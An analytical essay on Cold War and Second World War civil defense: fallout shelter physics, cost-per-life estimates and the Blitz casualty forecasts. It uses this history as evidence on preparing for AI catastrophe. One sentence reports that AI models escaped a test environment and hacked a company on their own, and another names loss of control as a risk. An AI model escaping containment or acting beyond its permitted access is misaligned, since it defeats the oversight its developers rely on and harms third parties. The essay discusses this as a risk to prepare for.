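# Civil defense history as evidence on preparedness against AI catastrophe

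## Civil defense, AI catastrophe and what counts as a return on preparedness

Civil defense is the protection of civilians from attack by non-military means, including shelters, warning, evacuation, supplies and training. It aims to keep people alive when an attack gets past military defenses. For about four decades of the Cold War, governments on both sides funded civil defense to prepare for a nuclear war that never came, though some spent lavishly and others very little. Few other records show over so long a period how societies decide what to spend on preparing for a disaster without precedent. For that reason, some people who worry about catastrophes involving artificial intelligence (AI) have started to study this history.

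Article 61 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civil defense by fifteen tasks, regardless of who employs the people doing them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reproduces the list in *Civil Defence in International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The tasks include warning, evacuation, shelter management, firefighting, decontamination, emergency repair of utilities and disposal of the dead. The treaty covers "hostilities or other disasters". American usage is less settled. An official 1948 report, which Lucie quotes in *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* (2019), referred only to minimizing "the effects of enemy action". In *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026), Thomas, Shelton and colleagues include natural disasters in their definition and point out that the lack of a clear legal definition hampers attempts to revive the field.

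The choice of definition affects how to judge whether the money was well spent. If civil defense means protection from attack, a siren that warns of a tornado is a by-product, whereas the wider definition counts that warning as part of the program's purpose. The narrow definition is better for accounting because it separates by-products from the intended benefits.

### A short chronology

German airships, and later bombers, killed or wounded thousands of Britons in the First World War. Britain responded by organizing civilians to fight fires and do other emergency work, in what Lucie calls the first civil defense program. Britain, Germany and Japan set up national programs between the wars and needed them in the Second World War. The United States created an Office of Civilian Defense in 1941, faced almost no attacks on its mainland, and abolished the office when the war ended.

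The Soviet atomic test of 1949 revived American interest in civil defense. Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act in 1950, and planners rewrote their plans each time the weapons changed. Bombers would take hours to arrive, so in the early 1950s they planned to evacuate the cities. Hydrogen bombs, hundreds of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, could then spread radioactive dust far beyond the blast. Intercontinental missiles cut the warning time to about half an hour, too little for an evacuation. In the 1960s planners therefore turned to fallout shelters, which shield people from radioactive dust but not from nearby blast or fire, though Congress never paid for a full program. By the early 1980s they had returned to evacuation with a plan called crisis relocation, which would move city dwellers to the countryside during a crisis, before any attack.

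State governors dealt with floods and hurricanes every year but never with a nuclear war, so they wanted to use civil defense money and staff for natural disasters. In 1980 Congress formally allowed some of this use. James Lee Witt, director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), ended the civil defense program in November 1993, after the Soviet collapse and the agency's poor response to Hurricane Andrew. It was replaced by all-hazards emergency management, a single framework of plans and agencies for storms, epidemics, terrorism and industrial accidents. Thomas and colleagues note that the American version has no distinct planning scenario for a military attack by another state.

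European countries are now rebuilding their civil defenses, some from almost nothing. Finland, Poland, Sweden and the Baltic states are restoring bomb shelters, building up stocks and training the public, according to *Le Monde* (2026), a summary of the French newspaper's reporting by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. Germany had no working public bunker in June 2026, according to Euronews' *L’Allemagne sans bunker public fonctionnel* (2026). By December its government planned to use metro stations and underground car parks, according to Euronews' *Niemcy wzmacniają obronę. Metro i parkingi mają stać się schronami* (2026). Poland has two shelters that meet its legal requirements, along with 52 lesser hiding places and 160 temporary shelters. They can hold 28,000 of the country's roughly 37 million people, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland builds emergency shelters for 28,000* (2026).

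### Disasters without a track record

A speculative catastrophe is a disaster that has not happened at the feared scale, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency. "Speculative" describes the evidence, and such a catastrophe may still be quite likely.

The usual way to evaluate a protective measure is to multiply the yearly probability of the disaster by the number of lives the measure would save if the disaster came, then compare the result with the yearly cost. For a river flood, the probability can be estimated from a century of water-level readings. For nuclear war, the record is the 77 years since 1949 in which rival states have had the bomb and none has used it in war. Assuming the probability is the same every year and the years are independent, a run of 77 such years would still occur one time in twenty if the yearly probability were about 4 percent, and almost every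 time if it were one in a million. The record therefore rules out little besides very high probabilities.

History is compatible with both a 4 percent annual chance of nuclear war and a one-in-a-million chance, so the value of a civil defense budget is very uncertain. At a 4 percent chance, a program that costs $1 billion a year and would save ten million people in a war saves an average of 400,000 lives a year. That is $2,500 per life, which would make it one of the best bargains in public policy. The same program would be indefensible at a one-in-a-million chance, because it would save an average of ten lives a year at $100 million each. Both calculations also assume that the chance stays constant from year to year, which is wrong for nuclear weapons and surely more wrong for AI, where the systems change within months.

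So planners have to rely on models, near misses, smaller incidents and expert judgement, all of which people can dispute in good faith. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

Four kinds of AI catastrophe recur in this debate. One is an AI-enabled cyberattack, in which the attacker uses AI to find and exploit software flaws faster, or in more places, than human hackers could. A catastrophic attack would disable power, water or payments across a country. Smaller attacks have already happened, and George Franco, a retired US Army Special Forces officer, describes two in Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026). In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's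 model Claude to try to break into banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face on their own.

In an AI-enabled biological attack, someone would use AI to help make or improve a pathogen. The evidence about this threat comes mostly from tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because the companies could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

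Cascading accidents can happen without an attacker. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways no designer foresaw and depend on each other so tightly, at such speed, that operators cannot isolate a failure before it spreads. Jackson, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) will increase both the unforeseen interactions and the tight dependence. It would be a nuisance if an agent entered thousands of orders for a part instead of one, but comparable errors by agents on a power grid would be a disaster.

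Loss of control is the most extreme of the four, and the one for which past experience offers the least guidance. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

### Resilience and prevention

Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock. Bengio and colleagues give an example of each for cyberattacks. Extra login checks help a company resist an intrusion, and dividing its network into sealed sections lets it keep working during one. Offline backups let it rebuild afterwards, and incident reporting helps everyone else prepare for the next attack.

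Prevention aims to stop the shock from happening. For example, a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or a government restricts who may use the model. In the sum above, prevention lowers the probability and resilience lowers the damage. The boundary between them is not always clear. Bengio and colleagues count the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences as resilience, although its purpose is to stop an attack before it starts. Cold War strategists drew a similar distinction between preventing war and damage limitation, which meant reducing deaths and destruction if war came anyway.

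One reason to spend on resilience is that prevention will sometimes fail. Another, which Jackson points out, is that most resilience measures work without anyone knowing who or what caused the trouble. A hospital with its own generator copes with a blackout whether criminals, a foreign state or a malfunctioning AI agent brought down the grid. But Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios, and his argument weakens as the damage approaches that level, because recovery from extinction is impossible.

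### Three kinds of return

The obvious return on preparedness is lives saved when disaster comes. Franco has this return in mind when he calls for the United States to strengthen civil defense against AI-enabled attacks. He argues that the country copes with hurricanes because unaffected regions send crews and supplies, but an AI-enabled attack could strike many regions at once, and communities would then have to look after themselves. He recommends first-aid and rescue training for volunteers, local stockpiles, and generators and stored food at home, and he points to Sweden and Taiwan as models. He does not estimate what these measures would cost or how many people they would save.

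Deterrence is a less visible return. An attacker who expects a city's people to survive and their government to hold out has less to gain from attacking or threatening to attack. Whether civil defense deters attacks is contested, because a rival may instead see a shelter program as preparation for a first strike.

Jackson makes a related argument about competition between countries, and cites Cold War civil defense among his precedents. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late but suffers 5 percent less damage from AI accidents eventually overtakes the country that got there first. This result depends on his setting the damage almost equal to the benefits. If AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year and 95 of damage, cutting the damage by 5 percent nearly doubles the net gain, from 5 to 9.75. If the damage is only 10, the same cut adds just half a unit to a gain of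 90. Resilience is still worthwhile in that case, but it gives a country a major competitive advantage only when AI does nearly as much harm as good.

The third return comes from dual use, when one capability serves both the feared catastrophe and ordinary emergencies. Roberts (2014) argues in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that scholars have mostly judged American civil defense on its failure to protect the nation against attack, and so have overlooked what its drills and agencies did in floods, fires and hurricanes. Civil defenders trained volunteers and taught people about fire and flood safety, and Roberts thinks they engaged the public more than homeland security programs do now. Jackson similarly expects biosecurity spending to help against natural disease even if no AI-enabled attack ever comes.

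These benefits are not automatic, however. FEMA's national preparedness staff worked mainly on civil defense and wartime mobilization, but when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, they had the people and equipment to assess damage and restore communications. Lucie recounts that reviewers found FEMA had not fully used these resources, partly because the federal response plan had no procedure for doing so.

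### Judging protection that no disaster has tested

Lucie describes Witt's reorganization of FEMA as killing a vampire that had drained resources for a war that "would be too horrible to ever recover from or would never happen". This combines two complaints, that the protection would not have worked and that nobody would have needed it. The peaceful end of the Cold War settles neither. It does not show whether shelters would have worked, because no nuclear attack ever tested them. It is only weak evidence that war was unlikely, because even at a risk of 1 percent a year, forty years in a row would pass without war about two times in three. The absence of an attack also does not mean the spending was wasted, just as a family has not wasted its fire insurance premiums if its house never burns down.

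Supporters of civil defense also cannot credit it with keeping the peace. Switzerland built shelters for nearly its whole population and Britain for almost none, yet neither suffered a nuclear attack. The comparison doesn't show that shelters failed to deter an attack either, because the countries differed in other ways that might explain the outcome, including Switzerland's neutrality and Britain's nuclear weapons.

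No civil defense program designed for nuclear weapons has ever faced a nuclear war. The atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki came before any such program existed, and the two cities had prepared for conventional raids.

The remaining evidence is partial, but there is a fair amount of it. Engineers can measure how much radiation a basement wall stops. Conventional bombing tested shelters, sirens and evacuation plans against weaker weapons. Historians can look up what legislatures agreed to pay and what the public believed, and inspectors can check whether the door of a 1960s shelter still closes. This evidence can't show how a program would have performed in a nuclear war, but a program that fails several of these smaller tests seems unlikely to have performed well.

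Measures against AI catastrophe are mostly at an earlier stage. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that resilience measures work in an AI context, but they rate some as more mature than others. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are among the most developed. Companies can practise these on ordinary intrusions, but nobody has had similar practice with a society-wide loss of control.

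## How many lives shelters were expected to save

Fallout shelters can protect people because heavy material absorbs radiation and the radiation from fallout fades fast. From this, American officials calculated that a national shelter program would save about 50 million people in a nuclear war. The physics has held up well, but much of the 50 million depends on guesses about how many bombs would fall, where they would land and what people would do.

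### How fallout kills and what stops it

A nuclear bomb that explodes near the ground sucks pulverized earth into its cloud, where radioactive gases condense on the debris. The debris falls back as particles the size of sand grains, and most of the dangerous ones land within a day. According to *Activities and Status of Civil Defense in the United States* (1971), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), the particles give off gamma rays that damage the ability of cells to reproduce, and the body gradually loses its resistance to disease. Almost all of the dose comes from particles outside the body, on roofs and on the ground.

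Planners measured radiation dose in roentgens. In a 1965 talk, Joseph Romm, an assistant director of civil defense at the Pentagon, gave the thresholds they used. At 200 roentgens, most people would be too ill to work but would probably live. A dose of 450 would kill about half of healthy people, and nobody would survive 1,000 (Romm 1966, *Background of Civil Defense and Current Damage Limiting Studies*). Romm admitted that the doctors who produced these numbers had very little experience to base them on.

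A shelter puts mass between people and the fallout particles. About 12 inches of concrete, 18 of earth or 50 of wood cuts gamma rays to a tenth, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, and two such layers cut them to a hundredth. GAO credited three feet of earth, which is two of those layers, with a thousandfold reduction, so these thicknesses are only rough. Distance from the particles also helps. The middle floors of an office tower are far from both the roof and the street, and the Office of Civil Defense's *Department of Defense Fallout Shelter Program* (1963) reported that 70 percent of the shelter space found in a national survey was above ground, in the inner core of tall buildings.

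The protection factor combines these effects in one number, the radiation dose received in the open divided by the dose received inside the shelter. If the outdoor dose is 4,000 roentgens, which is certain to kill, people in a shelter with a factor of 40 receive 4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 roentgens. Some may feel ill, but they should live. In an ordinary basement with a factor of 10, they would receive 400, close to the dose that kills half of those exposed. The EPA still uses this kind of number to label parts of buildings in a diagram in *Buildings as Shielding* (2018).

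Fallout also weakens with time. The dose rate is roughly proportional to time to the power −1.2:

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

Here t is the number of hours since the explosion and R₁ is the dose rate at one hour. Since 7 to the power 1.2 is about 10, every sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold. Romm called this the "rule of seven". In an example from *Radiological Dose Assessments*, a place with 1,000 rads an hour at the first hour has 100 at seven hours and about 1 at two weeks. (For gamma rays, a rad is close enough to a roentgen.)

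Between the first hour and hour T, someone in the open receives a total dose of 5R₁ × (1 − T^(−0.2)). In the example, that is about 3,400 roentgens over two weeks, including about 2,700 in the first two days. A shelter with a protection factor of 40 reduces the two-week total to about 85 roentgens.

This is why planners settled on two weeks. People in most of the country would need to shelter for less time, from a day or two up to a week. In the worst areas, even after two weeks, people could go out for only part of the day at first. By the same formula, a family that left the shelter after two weeks and then lived entirely outdoors would take another 200 roentgens over the next two weeks. Romm therefore expected people in the hottest spots to stay longer, clean up their surroundings, leave the area or keep sleeping in the shelter.

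### The official estimates

The best-known early estimate came from the Gaither panel, a group of more than ninety advisers named after its first head, H. Rowan Gaither. The panel gave its report to President Eisenhower in November 1957, and it stayed secret until 1973. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints the report with a skeptical foreword.

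In its middle case, the panel assumed that 2,500 megatons (equal to 2.5 billion tons of TNT) would hit a mixture of cities and military targets. About half of an unprotected population would become casualties. Fallout shelters for everyone would save nearly half of those people, or a little under 50 million in a population of 200 million. They would cost about $25 billion, or about two-thirds of a year's defense budget, including supplies for two to three weeks. For another $20 billion to $30 billion, blast shelters, which can withstand the pressure wave of an explosion, might reduce casualties to about 10 percent of the population. For the time being, the panel recommended only research on blast shelters.

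By November 1963 the estimated price of nationwide fallout protection had fallen to $2.35 billion. The Office of Civil Defense presented charts in which shelters raised survivors from 60 million to 110 million in a mid-sized attack, and from 30 million to 100 million in the heaviest one. The charts allowed for some people failing to reach a shelter or using it badly. The accompanying cost estimates assumed that 10 percent of the population would never enter one.

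The price fell mainly because planners decided to use ordinary buildings, with minor changes, instead of constructing special shelters. They could do this because they had relaxed the standard. GAO traced the minimum protection factor from 5,000 in the mid-1950s to 1,000 in 1959, 100 in 1960 and 40 in 1962. GAO gives limited funds as one reason for the change, but it was also sensible, because a decent basement gives most of the benefit of a bunker. In a large hypothetical attack, 46 percent of the people who lived through the blast would also survive the fallout without any shelter. With a protection factor of 15, the share rises to 90 percent, and with 40 it rises to 97 percent. Romm's figure for a factor of 100 was 98.5 percent.

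From 1964, the Pentagon treated shelters as a means of damage limitation, alongside missile defense, bomber defense, submarine hunting and strikes on Soviet missiles. *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), by the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, estimated that a full fallout shelter program would cost $5.2 billion, including private and local spending, and save 20 to 30 percent of the population, or 40 to 60 million people. The analysts put shelters first in nearly every defense they designed, because nothing else would save as many people per dollar.

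The estimated number of lives shelters would save stayed near 50 million from 1957 to 1965, even though the assumed attack grew from 2,500 megatons to more than 5,000. As an attack grows, fewer people survive the blast, but more of the survivors are in the path of fallout and need a shelter. The number of lives saved is therefore a poor guide to how the country would fare. In the 1964 study, shelters save 20 percent of the population in two very different wars. 90 percent of Americans survive an attack of 6,400 megatons on military targets alone, while 67 percent survive 2,000 megatons on cities. In Romm's main example, an attack designed to kill as many people as possible kills 144 million of 210 million Americans without shelters and about 95 million with them.

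The later estimates also show how many lives a partly built program was expected to save. GAO reported calculations for an attack in 1975 on a population of 226 million, assuming that the country also had a missile defense. The last column below gives the extra cost of each step per additional life saved.

| Program | Share of people with shelter | Deaths (millions) | Total cost ($ millions) | Cost per extra life saved |
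|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shelters | 0% | 104 | 0 | – |
| Shelters located by 1969 | 40% | 78 | 639 | $25 |
| Survey continued to 1975 | 54% | 74 | 995 | $89 |
| Ventilation kits for basements added | 68% | 63 | 1,059 | $6 |
| Subsidies for shelters in new buildings added | 86% | 55 | 2,166 | $138 |
| Special fallout shelters for everyone else added | 100% | 49 | 4,686 | $420 |

The first 40 percent of coverage achieves almost half of the possible saving in lives for less than a seventh of the cost. Fans and ducts that let more people breathe in existing basements were very cheap for the number of lives they were expected to save. On paper, at least, even an incomplete fallout program would have been useful.

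### What an attacker would have to spend

The Soviet Union could respond to a shelter program by building more bombs, so planners also had to ask how much it would cost to cancel the gain. The 1964 study's figures allow a rough estimate. If 1,000 megatons hit cities and 2,500 hit military targets, about 50 percent of the population would survive without fallout shelters and 70 percent with them. To reduce survival with shelters to about 52 percent, the Soviet Union would have to hit cities with 4,000 megatons instead of 1,000, which would take 300 more missiles with ten-megaton warheads. At the study's prices, the missiles would cost about $6.5 billion, compared with $5.2 billion for the shelters.

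That is close to even, which is better than most defenses could achieve. The same study found that the United States could offset every $10 million of Soviet missile defense with about $7 million of its own missiles. It also found that, for every dollar of American attacking forces, the Soviet Union would have had to spend $2 on defenses of all kinds to keep 60 percent of its people alive, and $5.90 to keep 80 percent alive. The American ratios looked better, partly because the United States was defending itself against weaker submarines.

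Shelters also looked better because the estimates assumed that the United States would strike first. The Director of Defense Research and Engineering expected 70 to 75 percent of Americans to survive a Soviet "second strike", an attack with the missiles left after an American strike, if the two sides spent equal amounts. Most citizens who thought about shelters pictured a surprise attack instead. In the study's main case, about 14 percent fewer of the population would survive if the Soviet Union fired first with everything it had.

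Two years later the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had become more pessimistic about large defenses. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* compared two packages for the 1968 budget, one costing about $10 billion and the other about $20 billion. He estimated that the Soviet Union could respond to either package by spending about the same amount on mobile missiles, which would restore its power to retaliate. Each package included only $0.8 billion for civil defense, which he still thought worthwhile because it would save another 3 to 4 percent of the population. He advised against spending a further $1 billion on special shelters, which would save less than 1 percent.

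### Cost per expected life

None of the official figures for cost per life saved include the probability of war. The $48 per life in the 1963 cost estimates, for example, is the cost if war is certain. The earlier sum of yearly probability times lives saved needs one change for shelters, because a government pays for them once and they last for years:

cost per expected life = C ÷ (L × [1 − (1 − p)^n])

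C is the cost of the program, L is the number of lives it saves if war comes, p is the yearly chance of war and n is the number of years the shelters last. The expression in square brackets is the chance of at least one war in that time.

As an illustration, suppose the Gaither panel's $25 billion program would last 20 years and save 50 million lives in a war. If the chance of war is 1 percent a year, the chance over 20 years is about 18 percent, and the program saves 9.1 million lives on average, at about $2,750 each. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the chance over 20 years is about 2 percent, and each life saved costs about $25,000. The calculation leaves out upkeep and the value of having the money earlier.

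Prices have risen roughly twelvefold since 1957, so $25,000 then is about $300,000 now. That is still cheap, since American agencies regularly approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per life saved. The program fails this test only at very low probabilities, such as the one in a million considered earlier. Anyone who put the risk at 0.1 percent or more mainly needed to know whether the 50 million figure was right, and it would have to be too high by a factor of ten or more for the program to fail.

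### Blast, fire and the months afterwards

A fallout shelter protects people who are far enough from the explosion to survive the blast, but most American shelters were in city centers, because the survey had looked for large, heavy buildings. GAO found 2.5 shelter spaces per person in major cities and fewer than 0.4 elsewhere, and it pointed out that the city centers might well be targets. McNamara's memorandum gives 140 million spaces in 1966, but only 35 percent of the population could count on one with a protection factor of 40 or more.

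In *Alternative Civil Defense Programs and Postures* (1964), William Brown of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, estimated how many lives shelters would save in two kinds of attack. If 5,000 megatons hit only military targets, he estimated about 30 million deaths with the existing civil defense program, and about 2 million with good fallout shelters for everyone and some blast shelters near bases. If another 2,000 megatons hit cities, fallout shelters would still prevent 28 million of the 30 million fallout deaths, but blast would kill 90 million people with or without them. Brown described the figures as illustrative, but they still show that the value of a fallout program depended heavily on Soviet restraint.

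Brown thought that blast shelters could save many more lives than most people realized. A program costing $5 billion a year for five years would have cut deaths in the second war to about 21 million. The Pentagon's analysts were less optimistic, and much of the disagreement is about warning time. People have to be inside a blast shelter before the explosion, whereas the Gaither panel estimated that they could enter a fallout shelter between one and five hours after it. In the 1964 study, filling 90 percent of the blast shelters instead of half would save another 10 percent of the American population, but nobody knew which occupancy rate was more realistic.

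In Brown's 13 war games, moving half of the city dwellers to the countryside nearly always saved more people than complete fallout shelters did. But he assumed a crisis long enough to move them, and he acknowledged that an enemy could target the places that took them in.

None of the estimates handled fire well. The Office of Civil Defense had no adequate data on deaths from fires spreading beyond the area of impact, so it left them out. It also left out the blast protection that fallout shelters incidentally provide, and assumed that the two omissions canceled out. Brown included an allowance for fire, but called it crude and "probably understated". He also pointed out that a building with its windows and walls blown in no longer has the protection factor that an engineer measured before the attack, which seems at least as serious a problem. He had no useful model for this loss, so his own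 calculations for fallout shelters in cities used the undamaged values.

The estimates cover whether people survive the blast and fallout, but not whether they survive the next winter. A stocked shelter in 1963 held 10,000 calories of food and 14 quarts of water per person, or about 700 calories and one quart a day for two weeks. The medical kit cost 25 cents per person, and planners meant it for use by people without medical training. All the supplies together cost $2.42 per space.

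The Gaither panel was certain that the country would need stocks of essentials for six to twelve months after an attack, along with protected factories for drugs and fuel. It expected these to be "problems of planning and ingenuity rather than items of major expense", which seems unlikely for a year's food for more than 100 million people. The panel conceded that far too little was known about how an industrial economy recovers. The 1964 study found that shelters did nothing to protect industry, so the more people they saved, the more would depend on whatever industry survived. Brown made what he called intuitive guesses that recovery would take three years after a war against military targets, if the country had good fallout shelters, and 40 to 50 years after one that also hit cities.

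It is unclear how many of the 50 million this removes. The number may be small in a war confined to military targets, with cities, farms and railways mostly intact. After a heavy attack on cities, hunger and disease could have killed a large share of the people the shelters had saved, but no official estimate before 1971 gives a figure for these deaths.

### Plans that the weapons overtook

Planners also had to build for future weapons, and their plans repeatedly went out of date. In 1950, President Truman's advisers proposed a civil defense plan with blast shelters in likely target areas. This made sense against bombs like the one dropped on Hiroshima, and few people outside government had heard of fallout. After the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb, officials turned from blast shelters and evacuation to fallout shelters. In 1957 the Gaither panel told Eisenhower that existing plans to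 protect the public had "become obsolete as a result of the growing threat".

The panel favored fallout shelters partly because they would remain useful against missiles, which undermined evacuation. Blast shelters, however, had to be within a few minutes' reach of the people who would use them because missiles shortened the warning time. The Joint Committee on Defense Production noted in 1976 that later improvements in accuracy and explosive power required them to be stronger too.

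The panel itself expected that from the early 1970s each side might be able to destroy nearly all of the other's city dwellers, even those in blast shelters. Its shorter-term predictions were less accurate. It warned that the Soviet Union could soon have enough long-range missiles to cripple the American bomber force, but according to the committee's foreword, the Soviets probably had fewer than a dozen ready at the time. The panel also wanted to combine shelters with much stronger air defenses against bombers, but successive governments later reduced those defenses because the main threat had changed.

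Romm told his audience that better enemy weapons would never make the fallout program obsolete. He was right in the sense that a wall that stopped 39/40 of the gamma rays in 1965 stops the same fraction today, and fallout still decays at the same rate. But the number of people who would live long enough to benefit from the wall did change. The weapons also changed the basic design of blast shelters and evacuation plans, so most of that work had to start again.

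The illustration above assumed that shelters would stay useful for 20 years. With a 1 percent yearly risk of war, the chance that war comes while a $25 billion program still works falls from 18 percent to about 5 percent if new weapons make it worthless after five years. The cost per expected life saved rises from $2,750 to about $10,200, and the government then has to decide whether to pay for the next program.

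## What happened when civil defense was tested by bombing

Conventional bombing tested civil defense in a way that nuclear weapons never have. Britain is the best place to start because its government recorded what damage it expected from German bombing before the Second World War, and counted the actual damage afterwards.

### The forecast of 600,000 deaths

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war for the British cabinet, assumed that a German air offensive would last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure another 1.2 million. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), traces how officials reached such numbers. In 1924 the Air Staff had concluded from the raids of 1917 and 1918 that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties. Through the 1930s officials multiplied ever larger expected tonnages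 by 50, and by 1937 most senior people in the civil departments no longer knew where the 50 had come from. The Air Raid Precautions Department then raised the figure to 72 because of reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona.

Departments took these numbers seriously. The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office expected to bury the dead in mass graves, since coffins would use up 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

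German attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war and injured about 235,000, as Titmuss reports in *Arithmetic of Stress*. Casualties were far below the 1937 forecast, even though the Germans dropped more bombs than it implied. At 50 casualties a ton, the forecast implies about 36,000 tons, and the Germans had dropped about 57,000 tons by December 1941. But they spread these over many months and many towns. The planners had feared that London would receive nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight, which is more than piloted aircraft dropped on it in the entire war. Each ton also did far less harm than expected. In night raids on large cities, a ton killed four or five people and injured 10 to 15, so the actual rate was between 15 and 20 casualties a ton.

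### Shelters in the garden, the street and the Underground

The government chose light protection for as many people as possible. Its main shelter was the Anderson, a small hut of corrugated steel that a family half buried in the garden and covered with earth. It protected against bomb splinters, blast and falling debris, but not a direct hit. Deliveries began in February 1939. Two months later Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Parliament that the government had delivered 300,000, enough for 1.5 million people (Hansard, 1939). Britain eventually issued 3.6 million Anderson shelters, according to the RAF Museum's *Air Raid Shelter Protection*. It also issued about 600,000 Morrison shelters, which were steel cages for use indoors, supplied as kits.

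Public shelters went less well. In March 1940 the government began building brick street shelters for 50 people each. Builders rushed the work and used mortar without cement in some of them, and a year later the government decided to demolish those. According to Spartacus Educational's *Public Air-Raid Shelters*, the London region had public shelter for 1.4 million people and household shelter for 4.5 million in February 1941, which left about one Londoner in five with no protection.

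Most Londoners did not use a shelter even when they had one. *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss's chapter on morale, reports that in November 1940, two months into the heavy raids, about 27 percent of people slept in Anderson or other household shelters, 9 percent in public shelters and 4 percent in Underground stations. The other 60 percent slept in their homes. The public shelters, apart from the stations, were only about 40 percent full.

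In December 1940 officials surveyed several South London boroughs and found that only about half of the people with a shelter very close by had gone into it, although they all had time. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if everyone had gone in, 250-kilogram bombs would have killed and seriously injured half as many people.

This estimate implies that going into a nearby shelter cut a person's risk of death or serious injury by roughly two-thirds. Call the risk outside 1 and the risk inside r. The average risk is (1 + r)/2 with half the people inside and r with everyone inside. If the second is half of the first, r is 1/3.

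That is a lot of protection from a steel hut, but it explains only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual casualties. If the same ratio had held across London in November 1940, with 40 percent of people in shelter, casualties would have been about 27 percent lower than with no shelters. Without shelters, a ton of bombs would then have caused perhaps 20 to 27 casualties instead of 15 to 20, still far below the 50 to 72 that planners had expected. This calculation applies an estimate for one size of bomb in a few boroughs to the whole city, so the numbers are rough. But it suggests that most of the 540,000 "missing" deaths reflect an error in the forecast rather than lives saved by civil defense.

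### The argument over deep shelters

Many people on the left wanted deep tunnels that would withstand a direct hit. The best-known advocate of these tunnels was the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had helped his father design some of the first gas masks and had been wounded by an aerial bomb in 1917. He made his case to the public in *ARP* (Haldane 1938).

In April 1939 the government rejected the idea of building bomb-proof shelters for the whole population. Anderson told Parliament that this could not be done in practice and that trying would be "a mistaken policy". He did accept heavy shelters for key points and vital services. The Labour politician Herbert Morrison asked why civilians did not deserve the same, and the Liberal leader Archibald Sinclair complained that the government was allocating protection according to the importance of the service instead of the danger to the people.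 When another member asked whether the reason was money, Anderson said it was certainly not.

Officials also feared what they called a "deep shelter mentality", in which frightened people would go underground and refuse to come out to work. This was partly why the government was reluctant to let people shelter in London Underground stations. Londoners moved in anyway in September 1940, and the government gave way.

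The fear turned out to be wrong. Even at the peak, only about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a station or public shelter. The Ministry of Home Security studied absence from work after raids on many towns, and the only important cause it found was damage to the worker's house. People who had lost their homes for good missed about six days on average. Thousands of people walked out of their cities every evening to sleep in the countryside, which alarmed officials in 1941. But those whose houses weren't badly damaged missed no more work than people who stayed at home.

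It is harder to say whether deep shelters would have saved more lives. *The Blitz*, a history on a British civil service website, reports a strong body of opinion that the government should have built them, as the engineer Ramon Perera had done in Catalonia during the Spanish Civil War. They would certainly have helped people whose garden shelter took a direct hit. The main objection is that they took too long to build, whereas steel garden shelters were already in place when the first bombs fell. Britain started digging a series of deep shelters alongside the London Underground in late 1940, but they were not ready until 1942, when the worst of the bombing was over. The London Transport Museum notes that people used them during the renewed attacks of 1944 and 1945.

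London had more shelter than people were willing to use, which also counts against deep shelters. A supporter of deep shelters could answer that people stayed at home because the public shelters were damp and badly built, and that the crowds on the Underground platforms showed they wanted deeper ones. This seems partly right. However, a government planning circular of April 1939, recorded in Hansard, had recommended public shelter for about 10 percent of people in exposed residential areas, and 13 percent of Londoners were using communal shelters in November 1940. The planners' figure was roughly right, although they misjudged why people would come.

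### The panic that did not happen

Forecasts of the public's psychological reaction were even less accurate than the casualty forecasts. In 1938, eminent London psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculated that this would have meant three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The London police commissioner asked for 17,000 regular troops, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control the crowds he expected to flee the city.

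During the raids of 1940 and 1941, hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illness. Suicides fell, and drunkenness fell by more than half. Greater London lost about 12 percent of its people in the year of the bombing. It had lost 17 percent in the summer of 1939, before the raids began, mostly because people expected them.

Later historians have asked whether the official account is too cheerful. Croft (2016) quotes a complaint that people tended to gloss over the serious psychological effects of raids. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* re-examined the medical evidence and found little sign that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but it leaves open how many people developed bodily symptoms from stress, many of whom doctors may have treated for stomach or heart trouble. Titmuss thought that many people hid their terror. The records therefore probably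 leave out a good deal of suffering, though it is hard to see how mass panic could have gone unrecorded.

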